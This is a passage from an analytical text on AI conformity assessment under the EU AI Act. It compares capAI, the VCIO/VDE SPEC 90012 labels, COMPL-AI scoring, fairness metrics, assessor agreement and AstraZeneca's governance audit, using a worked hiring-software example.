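Items 1 to 5 require the company to define its values, publish them, explain them to staff, set up a governance framework and name the person responsible for it. The remaining design items cover the system's objectives, ethical assessment, performance criteria and environmental impact. Floridi and colleagues put the criteria in the design stage so that nobody can pick a flattering measure after seeing the results.

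In the development stage, the project manager lists the data, checks their quality and compliance with data protection law, and describes how the team dealt with the risks it found. Similar items cover the choice of model. The data scientist records how well the model performed in training and justifies the hyperparameters, which are settings developers choose before training, such as how quickly the model learns.

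The evaluation stage begins with tests on data the model has not seen. The data scientist looks for patterns in the errors and explains how the team resolved or allowed for the main ones. The product owner then documents how the company will release the system and confirms that it still meets the criteria in real use. During operation, the company has to watch for data drift, where new data stop resembling the training data, and for gradual losses in performance. It also needs a schedule for ethical reviews and updates, a complaints process for users and a way of resolving problems. The retirement stage has two items, both about the risks of taking the system out of service.

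The project manager is responsible for 15 items, the product owner for 12, the top manager for seven and the data scientist for six. Giving the project manager so many items makes the protocol easier to complete, but the project manager is also likely to be under the most pressure to finish on time.

A long reference section gives more specific advice. Floridi and colleagues warn there, for example, that accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, and suggest precision and recall instead. If *TP* is the number of correct alarms, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of cases the system missed, precision is *TP*/(*TP* + *FP*) and recall is *TP*/(*TP* + *FN*). For the stadium cameras, recall is 9/10, or 90%, but precision is only 9/49, or 18%. A notified body would learn far more from these two figures than from the 99.9% accuracy in the company's file, but the protocol does not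 require either of them.

### Six items completed for the hiring program

Velden could complete much of the protocol with evidence it already has. The entries below use the figures from its earlier assessment.

| Item | Respondent | Velden's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Performance criteria defined | Project manager | Miss rates for women and men differ by at most 5 points; at least 85% of suitable applicants are in the upper half of the list |
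| 11. Data checked | Project manager | 400,000 applications, of which only 3,000 are from Germany; no sales in Germany for now |
| 23. Extreme values and protected attributes tested | Data scientist | The program misses 9.5% of suitable men and 12% of suitable women; too few volunteers to judge ethnic origin; very long CVs handled normally |
| 24. Patterns of failure identified | Data scientist | Lower rankings for people with employment gaps; hidden text moves applications up by 22 places |
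| 26. Criteria met in testing | Project manager | Yes: the gap is 2.5 points, and 89% of suitable applicants are in the upper half |
| 34. Monitoring strategy defined | Product owner | Recruiters at 20 employers read a random sample of low-ranked applications every three months |

The exercise is useful because item 24 would make it awkward for the data scientist to keep quiet about the hidden text, and item 34 forces the product owner to plan for errors that customers will never report. However, the entry for item 26 is less certain than it looks. The true gap could be as large as 5.4 points, and the protocol does not require a margin of error.

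Another company could satisfy all six items with a worse program. If the limit were 10 points, even Velden's first version would get a "yes" under item 26, and the completed protocol would look much the same.

### The datasheet and the scorecard

The summary datasheet is the simplest of the three documents. It follows the list in Annex VIII of the draft Act and has 12 entries, including the provider's contact details, the system's name and purpose, the countries where it is sold, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The last entry is an optional link to further information.

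The external scorecard has four parts. The company describes what the system does under "purpose" and lists the principles behind its development under "values". Under "data", it states where the data came from, how it obtained consent and whether the system uses protected attributes such as gender. "Governance" covers the person in charge, a contact for complaints, and the dates of first use, the last review and the next review.

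Floridi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented shop whose AI system recommends products. The scorecard lists fairness, transparency and inclusion as the shop's values and discloses that the system uses customers' gender and age. But a customer cannot learn from the scorecard whether the recommendations are worse for women or older people. An earlier chapter lists bias and explanation among the scorecard's contents, but the final four parts include neither.

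The risk score is even less complete. Floridi and colleagues write that the scorecard summarises information from the protocol "into an overall risk score", and in the chapter on the scorecard they suggest adding a quantitative score to the four parts. Version 1.0 of capAI provides no formula, scale or weights for calculating the score and does not specify which items count towards it. The text of their example contains no score either.

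Companies could score the same system very differently and all claim to have followed capAI. Suppose a provider completes everything except items 23 and 24, so it has neither tested for discrimination nor looked for patterns of failure. The risk score is 2/40, or 5%, if it is the share of all items left open, and 2/11, or 18%, if it is the share left open in the worst stage. A stricter company might give the worst possible score to any system that nobody has tested for discrimination.

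### Whether capAI delivers what it promises

The claim of independence is hard to reconcile with the protocol. Floridi and colleagues write that an audit must run separately from the organisation's day-to-day management, yet the respondents are the people who manage and build the system. Floridi and colleagues also describe an independent auditor who verifies the company's claims, but the protocol has no column for that auditor's findings. A company can add one, and a notified body could also work through the items. But *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) points out that under internal control, such audits can be first-party audits, in which the company audits itself.

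capAI makes assessments only partly comparable. Every company works through the same 40 items in the same order, so a reader knows where to find the test results in each file. But for 15 items a short description is sufficient evidence, and companies can describe different things. They can also choose among 18 measures of discrimination and fairness, some of which conflict. The earlier hiring example, with equal error rates but selection rates of 45% and 31%, has an "equal opportunity difference" of zero and a "statistical parity difference" of 14 percentage points. Two providers with identical systems could therefore publish different results by choosing different measures.

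capAI does better on measuring AI systems than on measuring the quality of an assessment. Its reference section explains how to calculate error rates and compare groups, but the protocol has no scale for judging the answers. Fifteen of the 40 items require the company only to have defined or documented something. Just three items, 20, 26 and 31, require the system to reach a certain level of performance, and the company sets that level itself under item 8.

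The fourth promise, accountability, is the most convincing. Each item has a named role, so Velden's data scientist could not easily claim later that testing for discrimination was somebody else's job. The company may also have to disclose the protocol in a lawsuit or to a business partner. Rejected applicants have less information, since the protocol is confidential and the scorecard is voluntary.

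Floridi and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism. They write that ethics-based auditing offers "a playbook" rather than "an answer sheet", and that auditors and system owners should work out suitable methods together for each case. The auditor's task is to make sure that the company asks the right questions and answers them adequately. This answers the complaint about documents well, because a competent auditor would reject an empty strategy document. But it works only if there is an auditor. It also weakens the claim of comparability, because results are hard to compare when companies develop their own methods.

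They also list seven criteria for a good procedure. It should:

- treat the AI system as part of its social and technical surroundings;
- leave a record of decisions and responsibilities;
- link unethical conduct to proportionate sanctions;
- fit the organisation's strategy and incentives;
- encourage constructive discussion;
- continue over time;
- lead to changes in the system.

Floridi and colleagues call these criteria aspirational and advise companies not to let the pursuit of perfection get in the way of good work. Of the four properties they promise at the start, only accountability is on this list. The procedure they describe here is a way to make developers think harder about their work, which is worthwhile but more modest than producing comparable, quantified assessments. Their main proposal against lenient auditors is to revoke the licences of both auditor and system owner when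 a system fails, but a company that assesses itself under Annex VI has no auditor's licence to revoke.

### Trials and the CompAI software

According to an undated page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, firms were helping to validate capAI. No results appear to have been published, so there is no good evidence on how long the protocol takes, whether two assessors would agree, or whether it leads companies to improve their systems.

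The most detailed attempt to put capAI into practice is a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. In *CompAI*, Van Schaik (2023) turned the procedure into a web application that guides a team through the 40 items and produces the datasheet and scorecard. He noticed that the protocol only measures whether certain documents exist, and worried that companies would produce "paper tigers", so he added five maturity levels to every item. At the lowest level, the company has no structured approach or documentation. At the third, it has formally adopted an approach and uses it, and at the fifth, it continuously improves that approach.

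The levels capture a real difference, since a monitoring plan is more useful when staff follow it. But they describe how well a company manages a task, not how well the AI system performs. CompAI also averages the levels, which can hide a serious gap. A provider at level 4 on 39 items and level 1 on testing for discrimination would average 3.9 out of 5. Van Schaik adapted the levels from models for data protection law and acknowledges that he had little scope to substantiate the wording for each item.

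He dropped capAI's fixed respondents because companies divide responsibilities differently. This makes the software easier to adopt but removes some of the protocol's accountability. Users enter a summary and a link to a document in their own files as evidence.

Two people reviewed CompAI, one from the AI consultancy DEUS and one from BUKO, a Dutch company that manages traffic around roadworks. Each attended a session of about 90 minutes with a presentation on the Act, a demonstration of the software and a questionnaire. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the DEUS reviewer gave it 75 and the BUKO reviewer 87.5. Both scores are good, but they measure how easy the software seemed in a demonstration, and neither company used it to assess a live system.

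The reviewers said that companies would need an explanation of what each document should contain. Van Schaik had found much the same weakness in capAI. The DEUS reviewer thought a legal professional should check whether the software met the requirements. BUKO saw no reason to invest in such a tool before the law required it, because compliance would bring extra costs and no extra revenue. The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 has probably prolonged that attitude.

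### capAI and the Act as adopted

Floridi and colleagues planned to update capAI regularly as the draft law changed. In July 2026, the research archive SSRN still listed the last revision as 22 July 2022, almost two years before the EU adopted the Act. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also still describes capAI as a procedure for the "proposed" regulation. capAI had more than 24,000 downloads on SSRN by July 2026, which shows plenty of interest but not how many companies used it.

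The table compares version 1.0 with the current law.

| Subject | capAI, version 1.0 | The Act now |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | No item for checking it against Article 17 | First check in Annex VI |
| Human oversight | No item | Required by Article 14 |
| Cybersecurity | Advice in the reference section, but no item | Required by Article 15 |
| Instructions for use | A copy with the datasheet, but no item on their content | Content set by Article 13 |
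| Serious incidents | An internal process for resolving problems | Report to the authority, normally within 15 days |
| Entry in the public database | No description of the data or logic | Short description of both |
| Maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules | €30 million or 6% of turnover for the data rules, €20 million or 4% for others | €15 million or 3% |
| Certificate from a notified body | Valid for five years | Valid for at most four years for Annex III systems |

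The fines and the certificate are merely out of date. The first four gaps are more serious, because the 2021 draft already contained those requirements. Yet Floridi and colleagues claim that capAI "satisfies all requirements for conformity assessments based on internal control". Velden could complete all 40 items without checking whether recruiters notice a wrong ranking, one of the most revealing tests in its own assessment.

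One chapter could also lead a provider to choose the wrong assessor. In it, Floridi and colleagues state that providers of stand-alone high-risk systems must involve a notified body if harmonised standards do not exist. This is true of biometric systems, but a company that makes hiring software must use internal control whether or not standards exist. They describe the rule correctly in an earlier chapter, so a careful reader would notice the contradiction.

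In other respects capAI goes further than the Act, which does not require Velden to publish its values, assess the program's environmental impact or plan for the program's retirement. A retirement plan would still be useful, because Velden must keep the documentation for ten years and the program may be retired before then.

capAI also assumes that the provider trains its own model, which was reasonable in 2022 but is now often wrong. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), from an international law firm, gives the example of a recruitment team that uses Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates. The team's employer may become the provider of a high-risk system. It could document the source of the model under item 14 and test the agent on its own applications. But it would probably be unable to complete items 18 and 19, on performance in training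 and the choice of hyperparameters, because the company that trained the model has that information.

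## The VCIO model and the scoring of ethical values

capAI's scorecard has room for an overall risk score, but nobody supplied a formula for it. A German group had published a much fuller way of grading AI systems two years earlier. Its leaders were VDE, an association for electrical engineering, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) proposes a label like the one on refrigerators, with a letter from A to G for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

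The letters come from the VCIO model, which stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general concern, such as transparency. Criteria define what it means to fulfil the value, and indicators are questions that help an assessor judge whether a system meets a criterion. Observables are the possible answers, ordered from best to worst, and an assessor can check which one applies.

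The group insists that nobody can derive the lower levels from the higher ones by logic alone. Its example is the water quality of a lake. People who drink from the lake want as little phosphate in it as possible, but the fish do better with more, so the same reading can be good or bad depending on the criterion. Somebody has to choose and justify the criterion, then do the same for the indicators and observables.

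### From transparency to a letter

*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012. It covers five values, because it renames justice "fairness" and moves the environmental questions under that heading. Ten of the 17 experts in the project group worked for BASF, Siemens, SAP or the testing company TÜV Süd, and VDE published no draft for comment. The group wanted the grades to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, then still a proposal, and to help buyers tell products apart. The specification is not a harmonised standard, so a provider who follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

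The four criteria for transparency are documentation of the data, documentation of how the system operates, intelligibility, and access to the system and its documents. One of the four indicators for intelligibility is how explainable the system is. On this indicator, an A requires that people can follow the system's whole logic, and a B requires that they can follow the reasons for a single output. A C requires an interface that shows the most relevant inputs and roughly how they interact. A D is for after-the-fact explanations that only experts can use, and a G is for a system that nobody knows how to interpret.

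The table applies all four indicators to Velden's hiring program, again with invented evidence.

| Indicator for intelligibility | Velden's evidence | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the provider choose the most intelligible model that can do the job? | It compared simpler models but chose a more complex one, and only authorities may see the comparison | D | 3 |
| How explainable is the system? | Recruiters see which parts of an application counted most and roughly how they interact | C | 2 |
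| Does the interface inform users adequately? | Velden based it on feedback from recruiters | B | 1 |
| Do the explanations inform affected people adequately? | Velden has written none for applicants | G | 6 |

An A scores 0 and a G scores 6. The four scores average 3, so the program gets a D for intelligibility. Suppose it gets a B for its data documentation and a C for each of the other two criteria. The four criteria average (1 + 2 + 3 + 2)/4 = 2, so the program gets a C for transparency.

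Velden might then use applicants' feedback to write excellent explanations for them, raising the last indicator from G to A. The average for intelligibility would improve from 3 to 1.5, which rounds to 2, or a C. The average for transparency would be 1.75, which also rounds to 2, so the final grade would still be a C. An employer comparing labels would see no change, even though rejected applicants would notice a big difference.

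### Averages and minimum levels

The AI Ethics Impact Group had advised against averaging indicator results. It compared two ways of combining results. In school, a B in one maths test can make up for a D in another. In a water quality rating, too much phosphate lowers the result however good the salt level is. The group preferred the second method and wanted each letter rating to require a minimum result on every indicator. It argued that all the indicators are necessary, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. For example, checking a system for bias achieves nothing if the company does not act on what it finds.

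VDE SPEC 90012 uses averages anyway, with a partial safeguard. An indicator can be a "negative anchor", so that a G on it forces a G for the whole criterion. But the only anchor labelled in the tables is a positive one, which gives a system an A for protecting personal data if its data set contains no personal data. Anchors also work only within a criterion. When an assessor combines the criteria into a grade for the value, a G counts as an ordinary 6.

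Averaging the scores can produce absurd results. Privacy has three criteria, and the only question under the first is whether the organisation complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An organisation that answers "no" gets a G for that criterion. If it gets an A on the other two, the average is 6/3 = 2, so its product gets a C for privacy even though the organisation is breaking privacy law. The product would fail if the first criterion had any minimum grade above G.

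Averaging also gives the indicators weights that nobody seems to have chosen deliberately. Fairness has three equally weighted criteria: fairness during development, with seven indicators; working conditions, with two; and the environment, with three. Before rounding, the indicator for whether the provider has any fairness metrics therefore makes up 1/21 of the fairness grade, while the one for how it disposes of electronic waste makes up 1/9, more than twice as much. A provider that did nothing about discrimination could still get a C for fairness if it treated its data labellers well and ran its servers on renewable energy.

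Minimum levels have their own drawbacks. If one bad answer determines the grade, a provider gains nothing by improving the others, and a system with one weakness can look as bad as one with a dozen. The group suggested adding a plus sign for systems that exceed the minimum on some indicators, which would restore a little of the incentive but make the label harder to read.

### How the context of use enters

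A grade describes the system. The group wanted a separate step to decide which grade is good enough, and adopted a matrix that Krafft and Zweig had proposed in 2019. One axis measures how much harm the system could do, considering fundamental rights, the number of people affected and the effect on society. The other measures how dependent people are on the decision. They are less dependent if a human reviews the result, if they can switch to another provider, or if they can challenge the outcome and have it corrected in time.

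The matrix has five classes. In class 0, which the group expected to contain most AI systems, no rating is necessary. Requirements increase from class 1 to class 3, where only decisions that humans can understand are acceptable. Class 4 is for uses such as autonomous weapons, where the group would prohibit AI decision-making. The same recommendation software could be in a low class when it selects clothing advertisements and a much higher one when it controls access to medicines.

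The group suggests, as an example, that a class 2 system might need at least a B for every value. If regulators put hiring software in that class, Velden's program would fail because of its C for transparency. That decision is up to regulators, who have not made it. VDE SPEC 90012 leaves minimum levels to companies, users and public authorities. The AI Act identifies high-risk uses but has no grades for them.

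Rating the system separately from its context is convenient because a provider can get one rating and sell to many customers. The group says that software for predicting whether offenders will reoffend should have the same rating in a parole hearing as in planning support after release. This works for questions about documentation but less well for fairness and reliability, because error rates depend on whom the system assesses. Velden's miss rates come from applications in the countries where it sells the program, and they might be quite different for German apprentices.

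### When two sets of weights reverse a ranking

Suppose an employer compares two hiring programs on transparency and fairness. A lower average is better.

| | Transparency | Fairness | Average with equal weights | Average if fairness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program X | A (0) | D (3) | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Program Y | D (3) | B (1) | 2.00 | 1.67 |

Program X wins if the values have equal weight, which the employer could defend because nobody has shown that one value is more important. Program Y wins if fairness counts double, which is also defensible because discrimination can deprive people of their livelihood. The ranking changes when fairness makes up more than 60% of the total weight. Further testing of the programs would not show whether the right figure is 50% or 67%. Requiring at least a C for fairness would exclude Program X whatever the weights.

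The same problem arose in *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), a much more technical project that tied the Act's ethical principles to benchmarks, which are standard tests for language models. The researchers divided each principle into technical requirements and found benchmarks for as many of these as they could. To test robustness, for example, they measured how much a model's answers got worse when the questions contained spelling mistakes. Every benchmark gave a score from 0 to 1 (best), and they took simple averages at each step.

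The 12 models tested have all long since been replaced by newer ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at 0.84, and the lowest score was 0.72. Llama 2-70B and Yi-34B tied at 0.75, but Yi-34B scored higher on technical robustness and safety (0.66 to 0.56) and Llama 2-70B scored higher on transparency (0.59 to 0.46). Doubling the weight of robustness would put Yi-34B ahead by about 0.74 to 0.72, while doubling the weight of transparency would put Llama 2-70B ahead by about 0.73 to 0.70.

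Guldimann and colleagues justified the simple average by noting that the Act does not rank its requirements. But a simple average gives equal weight to principles that were tested in very different ways. Every model scored 0.99 or 1.00 for privacy and data governance, partly because the available benchmark could not detect memorised personal data in any of them, so the high scores may reflect a weak test. Human oversight has no score because it depends on the whole system and the people using it, so COMPL-AI would not cover Velden's experiment with the misplaced applicant.

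The project aimed to help providers find weaknesses, and Guldimann and colleagues said explicitly that they did not want to rank models. They also identified areas that lacked good benchmarks, such as explanations of a model's output. Knowing about those gaps was probably more useful to a regulator in 2024 than the difference between scores of 0.75 and 0.77.

### Replacing the score with an argument

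Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems took a different approach in its AI assessment catalogue, which Poretschkin and colleagues published in 2021. Hauschke and Hildebrandt adapted a definition from it but not its method. The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, security, and data protection. For each one, the assessor first decides whether the need for protection is low, medium or high. If it is low, the assessor only has to give a justification.

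Otherwise, the provider analyses the risks in that dimension and sets targets, measurable where possible. It then documents what it has done about each risk in the data, in the model, in the surrounding software and during operation. Finally, it must argue that these measures meet the targets and that the remaining risk is acceptable. An assessor examines the argument for each risk, then considers conflicts between dimensions, such as a privacy measure that makes the system less accurate.

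Velden's case on discrimination would start from its 5-point limit on the gap between women and men and explain how its engineers brought the gap below that limit. A good assessor would ask about the margin of error and about employers who might refuse to review low-ranked applications after the sale, although nothing in the VCIO calculation would prompt either question.

This method is better for judging whether one system is safe enough, because a weak step in the argument stays visible. It is worse for comparing ten systems, since someone has to read ten arguments and each provider may have chosen different targets. The result also depends heavily on the assessor. A persuasive document can make a poor system look good, and an assessor who knows little about statistics might accept a test with 60 people as proof.

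### Three kinds of fairness that cannot all be equal

Measures of fairness can conflict, and even a perfect assessor could not remove that conflict when scoring a system for fairness. In the earlier hiring example, half of the applicants in group A and 30% of those in group B were qualified, so equal error rates led to unequal selection rates. A third measure is precision, the share of the people picked who are qualified. An employer might consider a program fair if this share is the same for both groups.

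The table starts with 100 applicants from each group. The program treats group A the same way throughout, and the last three rows show different ways of treating group B.

| | Qualified people picked | Unqualified people picked | Selection rate | Qualified people's chance of being picked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45% | 80% | 89% |
| Group B, equal error rates | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 31% | 80% | 77% |
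| Group B, equal selection rates | 28 of 30 | 17 of 70 | 45% | 93% | 62% |
| Group B, equal precision | 16 of 30 | 2 of 70 | 18% | 53% | 89% |

Each version is equal on one measure and unequal on the other two. With equal precision, a qualified person in group B has a much smaller chance of being picked than a qualified person in group A. With equal selection rates, the program picks 24% of the unqualified people in group B but 10% of those in group A. New York City's rules for hiring software compare selection rates, so the version with equal selection rates would do best under those rules.

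A better program could reduce these conflicts but would have to be perfect to remove them. With *t* and *f* again as the shares of qualified and unqualified people picked, and *p* as the proportion qualified, precision is *pt*/(*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, precision can be equal only if the program never picks an unqualified person. Selection rates would still differ, because the groups contain different proportions of qualified people.

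The figures for who is qualified may be biased too. If recruiters underrate people in group B, the true proportion of qualified people in the group may be 40% or 50% rather than 30%, and the program's measured error rates would be wrong. An employer who trusts the figures has a reason to prefer equal error rates, but one who suspects bias has a reason to prefer equal selection rates, which do not depend on anybody's judgement of who is qualified.

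Any score for fairness results must therefore favour one of these measures or mix them. COMPL-AI does this through its choice of benchmarks, one of which measures how far a model's income predictions depend on people's sex. VDE SPEC 90012 avoids the choice by grading the provider's process. A provider gets an E for having one fairness metric, a D for having several, and an A if it also developed them with affected groups, made them public and uses them throughout the system's life. All three versions in the table could get an A, and so could Velden's first program with its 6-point gap. The specification therefore rewards providers for measuring discrimination, which is worthwhile, but a buyer cannot learn from the grade how much they found.

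### What it takes to compare two results

VDE says its standards and testing procedures make requirements measurable and comparable. To compare two grades, a buyer needs to know that they have the same scope. A provider that leaves Germany out of its program's intended purpose avoids every question about German applicants. Assessors may also skip indicators that do not apply, which changes the number they divide by when averaging. If Velden got a G on one of four indicators and an A on the rest, its average would be 1.5, but skipping one of the A's would make it 2.

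Assessors must also use the same kind of evidence. Otherwise, one might read the provider's description of its data while another inspects the data. Under the specification, a supplier can prove the grade for a component, such as a model or data set, and the company that builds it into a product can use that grade without checking it again. This saves work, but the final letter grade can then combine new tests with evidence that is several years old.

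Finally, different assessors should reach the same result from the same evidence. Some of the wording in VDE SPEC 90012 makes this difficult. On one indicator for human oversight, a system gets an A if users understand it with "no effort" and a B if they need "little effort". The rule for rounding averages "to the next integer" is also slightly unclear. An average of 1.25 is a B if this means the nearest integer and a C if it means rounding up. The written example, in which 0.5 becomes 1, fits both readings.

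Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two assessors decide independently whether each of 100 hiring programs deserves at least a C for transparency. Both say yes to 70 programs and no to 10. They disagree about the other 20, and each is the stricter one in 10 of these. They agree on 80% of the programs. But each says yes 80% of the time, so they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% by chance alone. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

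If they had both said yes to 50 programs and no to 30, and again disagreed about 20, raw agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.58. Assessors who approve nearly everything can agree often without showing much skill at telling good systems from bad ones. For letter grades, a weighted version of kappa treats a disagreement between A and B as less serious than one between A and G.

No published study appears to compare the results of AI auditors who independently assessed the same system under VCIO, capAI or the AI Act, so nobody knows whether a B from one assessor means the same as a B from another. Such a study would not be difficult to run. Ten assessors could grade the same five files, and the organisers could then rewrite the indicators that caused the most disagreement.

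The closest recent work examines what companies want from an assessment tool. For *Navigating AI Conformity* (2025), von Zahn and colleagues interviewed experts, built a prototype and showed it to five focus groups. The software is designed to semi-automate assessments of fairness, explainability and performance, and to explain the results to outsiders such as regulators. One interviewee worried that an auditor might interpret explainability and transparency differently from the company. Others mentioned a shortage of specialists and the difficulty of choosing figures that managers would understand.

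The prototype shows trade-offs between performance and properties such as fairness, so that a company can see how much improving one would worsen the other. Two of the focus groups then completed a short survey with a scale from 1 to 3. On average, they gave the design principles 2.6 for importance and 2.3 for how well the prototype put them into practice. Simple quality labels got 2.6 and 2.1, so participants liked the idea more than the way the prototype carried it out. The survey measured opinions of the tool, and the study did not test whether two companies using it would rate the same system similarly.

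### One grade or a profile

A single grade suits people with little time. A small town may have one employee to choose its software for sorting applications, and she can filter a catalogue by letter much more easily than she can read five test reports. *From Principles to Practice* mentions this kind of filtering as an advantage of the label. A grade also gives providers a clear target, and they might compete for an A as refrigerator manufacturers do. But a refrigerator's energy grade measures one quantity, while a single grade for an AI system has to combine values such as privacy and fairness, which have no common unit.

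The Bertelsmann Stiftung presents the label as more nuanced than a yes-or-no seal, and six letters are better than one because an employer can see that a program is good on privacy but poor on transparency, and apply its own weights. However, each letter is already an average under VDE SPEC 90012, so the profile can still hide a G for missing explanations or a breach of data protection law.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes that providers audit the fairness of their own systems at fixed intervals and publish the results on a central platform. Users would see a link to the results just before using the service. Providers that comply could display a badge similar to the CE mark, and the Commission could check reports at random. The link is a good idea because it gives the people affected easy access to the results. The badge might undermine it, since people could easily take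 it as proof that a system is fair when it mainly shows that the provider published audit results.

The AI Act already gives each system a single grade, since a system either conforms or does not. In principle, the system must meet a minimum level on each requirement, so a provider cannot make up for poor cybersecurity with excellent documentation. A yes-or-no result is reasonable for deciding whether a product may be sold, but it does not help an employer choose between two programs that both carry the CE mark.

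A profile of measured results would be more useful for that choice than letter ratings. Velden's profile could list the miss rates for women and men, the margin of error and the company's limit. It could separately list the precision for each group and the number of recruiters who noticed a misplaced applicant. An employer who thinks Velden's 5-point limit is too high could then apply a 2-point limit and reject the program, because its measured gap is 2.5 points.

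## AstraZeneca's ethics-based audit

There is little evidence of how capAI or the VCIO model works in a large company, but Mökander and Floridi, who helped write capAI, have observed a different ethics-based audit from the inside. Their paper *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022) describes the 12 months they spent following the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI governance. The company had about 76,000 employees and an annual turnover of $26 billion. It used AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and prioritise reports of side effects.

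### The principles and the auditor

In November 2020 AstraZeneca's board published five principles for data and AI. A compliance document then broke each principle down into commitments. The table paraphrases one commitment for each principle.

| Principle | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Private and secure | Use data only in ways compatible with their intended use |
| Explainable and transparent | Be open about the strengths and limitations of AI systems |
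| Fair | Endeavour to use robust, inclusive data sets |
| Accountable | Apply governance in proportion to a system's impact and risk |
| Human-centric and socially beneficial | Have people oversee the systems |

An auditor would struggle to fail a system on any of these commitments. None of them includes a number, and a team that looks for inclusive data without finding any has still met the commitment to endeavour to use them.

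AstraZeneca is decentralised, so it let each business area develop its own procedures within these principles. It supported the business areas with an online playbook, an internal consultancy service and a board to review high-risk uses. It also commissioned an outside audit, which took place in the last quarter of 2021.

The auditor was a leading professional services firm, which the researchers had agreed not to name. It examined AstraZeneca's overall governance and then some individual AI projects in depth. For both, it interviewed staff and read sample documents. It did not review source code, inspect data sets or test any model's outputs. This surprised some employees, one of whom did not see what the audit had to do with AI.

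Mökander and Floridi defend auditing processes because it requires less access to confidential data and can improve systems that the company has yet to build. But they accept that it cannot verify what effects a self-learning system will have over time. Such an audit would help with the parts of an Annex VI assessment that concern the provider's organisation, but much less with the part on the system itself. At Velden, the auditor could have confirmed that the company had a procedure for bias tests and read the report on the 6-point gap, but would not have found the gap if nobody had run the test.

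The auditor was independent of the teams it examined, but AstraZeneca had written the principles, hired the auditor and was the intended reader of the results. This arrangement is reasonable for a company that wants advice, though it gives outsiders little reason to rely on the results.

The audit took 14 weeks. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, a companion paper (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024), reports that employees spent about 2,000 hours on the audit. That is equivalent to nearly four people working full-time for the 14 weeks. Another four full-time staff had been putting the principles into practice across the company since 2020. Neither paper gives the auditor's fee. If an hour of staff time cost €60, the 2,000 hours would cost €120,000, a trivial sum for AstraZeneca but 1% of Velden's yearly sales. A company of 80 people would need fewer hours, but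 it would also need technical tests, which AstraZeneca's audit left out.

### The researchers' access and funding

Mökander and Floridi joined weekly meetings online, both when employees prepared among themselves and when the auditor questioned them. They took notes and read working documents. They also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, finding new interviewees through earlier ones. They did not record the interviews because they wanted people to feel comfortable. This access, which few outsiders get, let them observe disagreements that a final audit report would probably have minimized.

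AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctorate, through a studentship that the University of Oxford administered. The researchers declare this and acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to produce positive results. They say they made their independence clear to the company and checked what employees told them against other sources.

The companion paper has closer ties to the company, since three of its five authors worked in AstraZeneca's research data office. They write that the whole team helped to "guide and coordinate" the introduction of AI governance, although according to a footnote the two academics observed and documented it. The company's influence is more likely to have biased the general verdict than the specific problems they report, several of which are rather embarrassing for AstraZeneca.

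### Deciding what counts as AI

AstraZeneca had trouble deciding which systems its principles covered. The internal audit department worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used safely for years. One manager insisted that their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistical techniques.

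The company stopped looking for a definition and listed examples in its playbook. One example is the t-test, a routine check of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. It is out of scope when a researcher uses it to analyse data, but an automated statistical test that helps assign patients to groups in a clinical trial is in scope because the result affects people. The company then classified each system in scope as low, medium or high risk, depending on the harm it could do and how much it decided without human judgement.

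These examples are probably more useful to a busy developer than a definition would be, but they did not give AstraZeneca a complete list of its AI systems. The auditor therefore had to rely on the business to identify projects for the in-depth reviews, which is a serious weakness. Suppose a company has 100 AI systems, ten of them with serious problems. An auditor who picks five at random has a 42% chance of including at least one of the ten. If managers suggest the five, nobody can calculate the chance, and it may well be lower.

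### Common standards for different business areas

The research and commercial divisions worked with AI differently. Researchers often built their own AI systems, understood the statistics behind them and had a central office to manage their data. Sales staff mostly used analytics software as a tool, and their data work was spread across local markets. The two groups also understood "risk" differently. Many researchers thought of harm to patients, and some colleagues with years of experience in data protection immediately thought of privacy breaches. Commercial staff tended to think of money and contracts. The divisions cannot consistently apply a rule that high-risk systems need more scrutiny if each defines risk differently.

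The auditor kept the same objective everywhere but varied how it checked each area. Mökander and Floridi recommend uniform procedures for checking legal compliance, and local ones for open-ended questions about how a team manages risk. The companion paper gives somewhat different advice. It warns that a multinational cannot always audit every part of the company against the same legal standards, because laws differ between countries, and recommends a harmonised, company-wide risk audit that leaves managers room to justify their choices. Both recommendations are sensible, but a manager who read both papers would still not know exactly what to standardise.

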